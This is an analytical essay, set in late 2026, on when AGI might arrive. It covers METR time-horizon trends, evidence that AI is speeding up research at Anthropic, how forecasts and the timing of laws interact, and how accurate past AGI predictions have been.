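| Lead time | Real example | 2-year median | 5-year median | 10-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 months | White House accord, from signing to hiring auditors | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| 18 months | Illinois audits; most of the SAFE AI Act draft | 41% | 19% | 10% |
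| 24 months | EU enforcement for general-purpose AI, from the law's entry into force | 50% | 24% | 13% |
| 40 months | First EU high-risk rules, from the law's entry into force | 69% | 37% | 21% |

### When the latest start is already past

If L is longer than t(q), the latest start has already passed. Some advocates' own forecasts put them in this position. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei pointed to powerful AI arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on January 1, 2027, which is unlikely, most of it would take effect in July 2028, just after that period. Hinton said in September that perhaps a year was left to set limits. If he meant that the limits must be working by then, a law with an eighteen-month lead time would have had to pass by March 2026, six months before he spoke.

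Under Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, the deadline depends on how much risk a legislator will accept (q). He gives a 28 percent chance that AGI arrives by January 2029, so a legislator who accepts that risk has until July 2027 to pass a law that takes eighteen months to put into effect. His forecast reaches 10 percent sometime in 2027, so a legislator who will accept only that much risk should have passed the law by June 2026 at the latest.

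Such a law can still be worth passing, because with a five-year median there is an 81 percent chance that AGI arrives after the eighteen months are up, when the rules are ready. The deadline given by the formula is only the point where the risk exceeds what the minister was willing to accept. The risk rises gradually, and in this example each extra month of delay adds about one percentage point to the chance that AGI comes first. But an advocate who expects AGI within a year should be more interested in emergency powers than in audits that begin in 2028.

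### Deadlines from the calendar

Other deadlines come from the legislature's timetable. In September 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that, according to people familiar with the negotiations, a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only viable option before 2027. A new Congress begins that January, and bills the old one has not passed will lapse. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned and wrote that "The AI policy window is open, for now," though the same could reasonably be said of almost any bill in the autumn of an election year.

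An eighteen-month deadline can even come from the political calendar. By July 2028, eighteen months after the new Congress begins, many members will be campaigning for the November election. In the EU, the presidency of the Council, where national ministers meet, rotates among countries every six months, and three countries in a row share an eighteen-month program. The current program began with Ireland in July 2026 and runs through December 2027. The AI Act's original schedule also used round numbers, with rules starting about 6, 12, 24 and 36 months after the law entered into force.

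A political window for legislation can open without any change in AGI forecasts. LawAI reports that the announcement of the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model moved Trahan to support Obernolte's bill. Passing a law can also close the window. In October 2026, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that it could "slam" the window shut and prevent stronger regulation later. Lehane, by contrast, asked for "meaningful action over policy perfection."

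They disagree partly about whether legislators will return to the subject after passing a first law. The EU's experience gives some support to both men. It returned to its AI Act within two years, and the changes were mostly postponements, but they also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.

### From the deadline back to AGI

Many different forecasts produce the same deadline, so a campaign for Parliament to act by June 2028 does not imply that the campaigners expect AGI in June 2028. A deadline of eighteen months for starting work could come from a ten-year median, a 20 percent limit on risk and a lead time of 21 months. It could also come from a five-year median, a 36 percent limit and the same lead time. If the campaigners used the formula, the deadline plus the lead time gives t(q), which is usually an early date in their forecast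 rather than the median.

If advocates have only until a certain date to pass a law, it does not follow that AGI will arrive then. If a government called its next election a year early, advocates would have less time to pass their law, but engineers would not finish AGI any sooner. A need to act by some date is not evidence either, since it has no effect on when the technology arrives.

Planning can lead to the same mistake in a less obvious way. A small organization can't prepare for every possible arrival date, so it may decide to finish its part of the work by 2029. Some people plan for early dates because they think their work would matter most if AGI came early. Either choice can be reasonable. But after a few years of planning around 2029, the staff may start to treat the date as a prediction, and outsiders are even more likely to do so.

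Policy can affect when AGI arrives by changing the pace of AI development. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, make companies observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities." Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. Suppose a forecast puts the median arrival of AGI five years away without the law, and the law takes effect in eighteen months and halves the yearly chance of arrival from then on. The median would move to eight and a half years, but the chance of AGI within the first eighteen months would stay at 19 percent because the law would not yet be in force. That chance could rise if companies hurried to finish their most ambitious projects before the limits applied.

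Chip controls could also slow AI development, but their effect on when AGI arrives depends on which developers they slow. If an American company is going to build the first AGI anyway, the tighter limits on sales to China that Amodei wants may hardly change the date. Limits on the leading American developers would probably change it more.

Forecasters should state what policy they assume. Two people who agree completely about the technology may still give different dates for AGI. One may say 2031 because she expects governments to do nothing, and the other may say 2035 because he expects a law like the SAFE AI Act.

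## What is the evidence, in late 2026, that AGI is one to three years away?

The evidence for a short timeline comes mostly from software. AI agents can finish longer and longer programming tasks, and they appear to be speeding up research at the companies that build them. Forecasters extend these trends until AI can do AI research without people, then estimate how soon AGI would follow. The first step draws on measurements, but the second is mostly judgment.

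### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, publishes the trend that forecasters rely on most. It measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The horizon indicates how difficult a task the model can handle, not the time the model takes. An AI agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would.

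METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

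Here t is the time a human expert needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which the formula gives 0.8. If β is 0.6, for example, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours has an 80 percent horizon of two hours.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Two and a half months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, mentions that figure in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* but doesn't take it literally. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long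 a person would need.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. Its older set of tasks had given an estimate of 165 days since 2023, with an interval from 129 to 211, so revising the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time for that period by about a fifth.

The new set was already too easy. METR said in the same release that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert checked METR's data on October 6 and found no later update. The best-known trend in AI forecasting is therefore little help in assessing the models of late 2026, except to suggest that they are probably beyond the range METR can reliably measure.

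### How far the date moves

Suppose that AI could take over AI research once it reached some target horizon H. Starting from Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and assuming steady doubling, the wait is

D × log₂(H / 12 hours)

where D is the doubling time. A target of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is 7.4 doublings away. The table gives the resulting dates for three targets and three doubling times. The fastest comes from *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that puts recent growth at tenfold a year.

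| Target (50% horizon) | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months (since 2023) | Every 6.5 months (since 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 167 hours | March 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year, 2,000 hours | April 2028 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| Three working years, 6,000 hours | October 2028 | April 2029 | December 2030 |

The dates run from March 2027 to December 2030, though all of them use the same starting point. If a model has to succeed at the task 80 percent of the time, and the 80 percent horizon starts at a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, the wait grows by 2.3 doublings, or ten months at the middle rate. Measurement error also makes the dates uncertain, since the interval for Opus 4.5 covers almost two doublings, or about eight months.

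Nobody knows how long an AI's time horizon must be for it to automate coding. In their April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained why they had brought forward their forecasts for an "Automated Coder," an AI so useful that a company would lay off all its human software engineers rather than give it up. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he cut the 80 percent horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. He now estimated that horizons were doubling every four months, and at that pace this change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

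By August, the same forecasters had come to prefer a different method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will keep getting faster.

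There is good evidence that AI progress sped up at some point. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures and found strong signs of acceleration in three, including METR's time horizon. The likely cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores had risen two to three times as fast as those of other models, though Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate.

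Even a perfectly measured time horizon would be an incomplete measure of progress toward AGI. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours. An experienced employee gets much more done in that time. METR also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

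### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The alternative is to look inside the companies, which for a long time meant asking the staff. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on an employee survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found the survey weak because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case depended substantially on material the public could not see.

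METR had reason to be wary of what people say about their own speed. In its early 2025 experiment, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they used AI (interval 2 to 39 percent). When METR (2026) tried to repeat the measurement, it thought AI probably did make developers faster by then, but its data were very weak evidence of how much. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. Some developers also now ran several agents at once, which made their time hard to record.

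Time saved can also be a poor guide to value. METR (2026) points out that people with AI tools may take on extra tasks that the tools do quickly but that were hardly worth doing before.

METR got much better access for its next attempt. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time investigators inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

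METR concluded on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. The main public evidence for it is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

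METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen "signs of life." *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

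Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's independence was also imperfect. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

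The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of progress. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

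*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while the private version said it might plausibly be more. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

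The public evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but its size is very uncertain. The 80 percent figure is an expert guess by people who have seen the secret data, and everyone else has to decide how much to trust them.

### From twice as fast to runaway progress

A doubled pace would not by itself bring AGI within three years. Forecasters who expect that believe the speed-up will feed on itself.

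Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much faster the researchers themselves must be. If computing power grows no faster than before, then better algorithms have to account for all the extra progress. She estimates that algorithms must therefore be improving two to three times as fast as they used to. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computers for their experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each:

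rate of progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same computers, researchers must work four times as fast to double the rate and nine times as fast to triple it. Cotra then allows for easy ideas running out sooner and estimates a speed-up of roughly tenfold, which she stresses is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, twelvefold, but the agreement is weak evidence given what METR has said about such reports.

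Her colleague Thomas Kwa (2026) derives a lower bound from Anthropic's announcement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He notes that others at METR disagree.

Whether the acceleration compounds matters more than which of METR's estimates is right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Anthropic now makes as much progress each year as it used to make in two. If it stays at that speed, eight years' worth of progress at the old pace takes four years. If its speed instead doubles after every two years' worth, the same progress takes less than two years, in steps of twelve months, six months, three months and six weeks. Starting from METR's lower figure of 1.4 years' worth of progress per year,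 it takes nearly six years at a constant speed and about two years and eight months with the same compounding.

Cotra says a naive extrapolation of this kind implies superintelligence within a year. But each step assumes that faster researchers are enough, and they may soon have to wait for computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would buy them more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, which is separate from the compute used for experiments.

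Tadepalli uses a formula much like Cotra's, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labor becomes ten times as productive and compute stays the same, progress speeds up about 3.5 times. If experiment compute also grows tenfold, progress speeds up ten times. He concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. The exponents roughly explain why. If labor and compute grow at the same rate, labor accounts for 55 percent of the speedup, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent.

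If Tadepalli is right, the feedback is weaker than it looks. AI can write code for more experiments almost at once, but chips and power stations take years to build. A company can move computers to research from other work, but only until all of them are doing research. Published figures would help settle this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power, but they cover a single moment, so we can't tell from them how fast the share for experiments has grown. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway.

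Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, because alignment is still so uncertain. His role gives his concern about runaway progress some weight, but it leaves open how soon such self-improvement might begin.

Kaplan also published a chart of Anthropic's pretraining loss in response to a similar chart from OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of its training, and it falls over time at both companies. It helps forecast how strong a model will be after that stage, but it doesn't measure what the model learns in the second stage, including much of its skill at science and coding. Nobody has shown what level of loss would amount to AGI.

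### A different answer from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

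But in an interview published a month later, on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom The News International describes as the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have meant something modest, since the term can cover any use of AI to help build the next model. Things may also have changed during the autumn. The October report deserves more weight than his remark because it contains measurements.

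AI may be contributing to research even if progress is steady. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. That would be very different from a runaway feedback loop, and a forecast based on Anthropic alone doesn't account for this possibility.

### What the forecasters now think

Several forecasters changed their dates within two weeks of METR's report. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published new forecasts on November 10. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the milestone of a "Superhuman AI Researcher," meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on such AIs than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put a 50 percent chance on this happening before 2029. By November, all the group's forecasters thought it would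 probably happen during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress.

In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic's median forecast for AGI was the end of 2029. He wrote in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* that his predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish. On November 17 he updated the essay, moving his median to around the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report. Elsewhere, he suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence, assuming no slowdown.

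Larger groups have given much later dates, though they gave them earlier. The table puts the different kinds of forecast together.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | AGI that meets Barnett's four conditions | Median October 2033 |
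| Toby Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50 percent before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Jurkovic | November 2026 | AGI | Median around the end of 2027 |

A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites an even later figure, a median of 2081 from a survey of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Such surveys are a poor guide to what the same people would think after the events of 2026. The gap is still large, and different definitions can't explain all of it, because Jurkovic's AGI and Ord's transformative AI are at least roughly comparable.

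The newest forecasts are also less independent than they look. Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project both changed their forecasts because of one report about one company, and most of the report's best evidence is redacted. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for comments on her analysis of the same report. If METR has misjudged the cause of the acceleration, all of these forecasts are too early for the same reason.

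Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that uses somewhat different data, Anthropic's internal figures on AI research. Todd projects that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027 and might have nearly automated it by the end of that year. But the data also come from Anthropic, and a smooth trend in the easier parts of the work may not continue in the harder parts.

### What the proofs show

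The most striking AI results of autumn 2026 were in mathematics. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Four days later OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying two large grids of numbers. It establishes exactly how fast the number of steps needed grows with the size of the grids, and many researchers had expected a different answer.

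These results rule out some old reasons for expecting AGI to be far away. It is hard to maintain that AI can only rearrange existing knowledge when it has helped to prove something people had failed to prove for more than 160 years. The proofs also suggest that, at least in mathematics, the limit is now far beyond METR's sixteen hours.

Mathematics, however, is unusually well suited to AI. Alpöge's proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An AI can try an enormous number of arguments, discard those that fail, and learn from those that succeed, without anyone reading them. No program can check in the same way whether a company should buy its rival or whether a teenager needs a different therapist. Alpöge also guided the approach for much of the work, until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

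AI research is harder to check than proofs but easier to check than office work. A computer can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss or raises a benchmark score. The choice of which expensive experiment to run is harder to check, because results may take weeks and nobody sees how the alternatives would have turned out. The proofs are therefore better evidence for automated AI research than for AGI.

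### The case for a longer wait

The best argument for longer timelines is consistent with nearly all of this evidence. Much intellectual work can be learned only by doing it in the real world, which limits how fast the learning can go. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, discusses this idea using the examples of self-driving cars and agents that book travel. Narayanan has argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Developers have to test these systems in real conditions to find failures to learn from. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while the systems still have bugs.

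AGI has to do nearly all intellectual work, so this limit would apply in many fields. Faster research at Anthropic won't make a two-year drug trial finish sooner, or reveal in a week whether a five-year investment was wise. Much of the relevant knowledge is also in companies' private records or their employees' heads. On this view, AI could advance rapidly in programming and mathematics in 2027 and still take another decade to become a competent hospital manager.

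People don't need a decade, though. A capable graduate can learn most jobs in a year or two, from far fewer examples than today's AI uses. If automated researchers discovered how to make AI learn as efficiently, the limit would matter much less, and millions of copies could share what each had learned. Whether they could discover this may be the central disagreement about the step from automated research to AGI, and the measurements of 2026 provide little evidence about it. They show how fast AI improves at tasks with clear answers, but not whether more of the same improvement leads to a new way of learning.

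The recent pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies raised performance quickly by spending more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They could multiply that spending while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it becomes a large part, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. According to the same post, the pace still suggests a median of about three years to AGI.

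A similar limit affects an older argument for expecting AGI soon. *Views on when AGI comes* discusses a version by the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that the chance of reaching AGI in any one year is now unusually high, because AI companies are increasing their computing power so fast that they are passing through the amounts AGI might require much more quickly than before. The essay replies that AGI may also require more understanding, and admits having almost no idea how much. Shulman's reasoning also implies that the yearly chance will fall if companies reach the limit of what they can spend without getting to AGI.

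Revenue is a partial test of how useful AI is, because customers pay for useful work whether or not a computer can grade it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. That growth is hard to explain if AI is good only at tests. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate would have risen simply because Anthropic became a larger share of the total. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing that fast now that it is large.

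The speed limit that Narayanan describes applies much less to AI research itself. AI companies run the experiments on their own computers, many of the results are numbers, and nothing has to be tested on customers. Someone can therefore expect AGI in the late 2030s and still think that AI may automate AI research by 2028. The earlier date is the relevant one for the loss of control that Christiano fears.

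## How accurate have forecasts of AGI been?

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and almost every date that has passed was too early. In the last few years, though, most forecasters have expected AI's next abilities to arrive later than they did. Both records matter in deciding how far to trust a forecast of 2027 or 2028.

### The pioneers

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took thirty-nine. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do," which is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI today. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved." In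 1970, a magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years," though he later said it had misquoted him.

These predictions all appear in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website. It also lists predictions by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was confident in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010, and the statistician I. J. Good, who thought in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not exist before 2000.

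As its name suggests, the site leaves out people whose forecasts were right, and there were many of them. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists about when human-level AI would arrive. He surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980, and most of his respondents apparently thought it would not arrive by 2014. The famous quotations therefore make the field look more optimistic than it was.

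### Twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If the predictor had named a year with a 50 percent chance, he used that year, and if the predictor had given a range, he used the midpoint.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions labeled "expert" (34 percent) and 13 of the other 33 (39 percent). One cynical explanation is that a date twenty years away makes a researcher's work seem important, but the researcher will have retired by the time the date turns out to be wrong.

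Another cynical theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. To test it, Armstrong and Sotala took 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22 percent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the theory.

The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts predict no differently from laypeople, rests on a mistake, as they now agree. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet column labeled "expert authority" recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, not who they were. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, therefore appeared in both groups.

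Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away. The figure was 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers, and 13 percent for everyone else. Half of that last group's predictions put AGI more than 75 years away, compared with 8 percent among the AGI researchers. The people building AGI may expect it soonest because they know more, but someone who thinks AGI is a century away is also unlikely to spend a career on it. The same doubt applies to forecasts by the staff of AI companies today.

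Most of the preference for dates about twenty years away remains after the correction. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 show the same pattern, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a bad sign for the rest. But someone who said in 2005 that AGI was 20 to 25 years away was predicting 2025 to 2030, which now looks like a respectable guess. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* accepts that when predicted dates are spread over a century, most must be wrong, but notes that the spread as a whole can still be informative.

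Armstrong and Sotala also gave a good reason to expect poor forecasts, and the spreadsheet error doesn't affect it. Experts judge well when they repeatedly face the same kind of problem and quickly learn whether they were right, but AGI forecasters get no such practice. People can also estimate how long hard work will take much better than they can estimate when someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight and suggested that its age hinted it was probably not about to be solved, but Alpöge and Claude proved it fourteen years later.

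### What AI researchers said in surveys

Surveys capture views beyond those of the most outspoken forecasters. Katja Grace and her colleagues ran surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asking when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019 with different wording, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

| Survey | Who answered | Year by which the chance reaches 50 percent |
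|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 2058 |
| 2019 | A new group of AI researchers | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 authors at the same two conferences as in 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 2047 |

Expert opinion was less settled than the first three, almost identical medians might suggest. The median date then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months between the last two surveys. ChatGPT and its successor models came out in that period, and they evidently surprised AI researchers. The larger sample may account for some of the change, but the questions were nearly the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

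The earlier forecasts were also less stable than they look. When Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents three years later, that group's date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076.

The wording of the question affected forecasts much more than ChatGPT did. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that in 2023 Grace's team asked a separate group of respondents about all occupations. Their median was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. A preference for humans in some jobs, such as the priesthood, shouldn't explain the gap, because the researchers told both groups to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human. Most respondents probably had no firm date in mind.

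The medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 percent chance by 2035. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, using judgment at both steps. The resulting estimate of 2047 may not be a year that any respondent gave.

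Researchers can at least check survey forecasts of smaller milestones, which often put the dates much too late. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027. The next year they said 2025, though AI could perhaps already do it in 2023.

An even larger miss came from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one, on the equations that describe fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

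### Professional forecasters were slower still

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament, described by Hadshar, in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 89 experts made predictions and tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by 2025. The experts gave it 8.6 percent. A Google DeepMind model reached that standard in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42.

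Even good forecasters will sometimes see an event happen that they gave a 2.3 percent chance, but these superforecasters made other mistakes too. 80,000 Hours notes that some of their predictions about how much computing power companies would use to train AI had already proved wrong. The median forecast among 33 of them was a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2048.

Forecasters on Metaculus changed their minds much faster. In 2020 they thought AGI was about 50 years away, and four years later they thought it was about five, so the expected date moved roughly 40 years earlier. New evidence should sometimes move a good forecast earlier and sometimes later, because forecasters who can predict the next change should already have made it. The repeated shifts in one direction suggest that for years, Metaculus users gave each new model too little weight.

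The median Metaculus forecast then began to move later, from 2031 in February 2025 to 2033 in February 2026. Todd, however, finds that AI was progressing faster than most forecasts had predicted at the time. This mismatch may be partly because the Metaculus definition of AGI requires a system that can assemble a model car.

Todd compared forecasts with results for the eighteen months to October 2026. Many of the forecasts came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, on which he sits. Superforecasters and the general public were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

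| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
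| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than those of most experts but still missed by a wide margin. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel have since raised their expectations of AI's impact, and they did so within nine months.

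Ajeya Cotra's record is more mixed. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she graded predictions for 2025 that she had registered the previous December. She had been too optimistic about almost every benchmark. But she expected the revenue rate of three leading companies to rise from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. She suspects the starting figure was too low, which would make her error smaller.

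Cotra then listed things she was about 80 percent sure AI would still be unable to do at the end of 2026. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Cotra had overestimated how well AI would do on tests in 2025, but a year later she underestimated what it could do in research mathematics.

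### Claims by company heads

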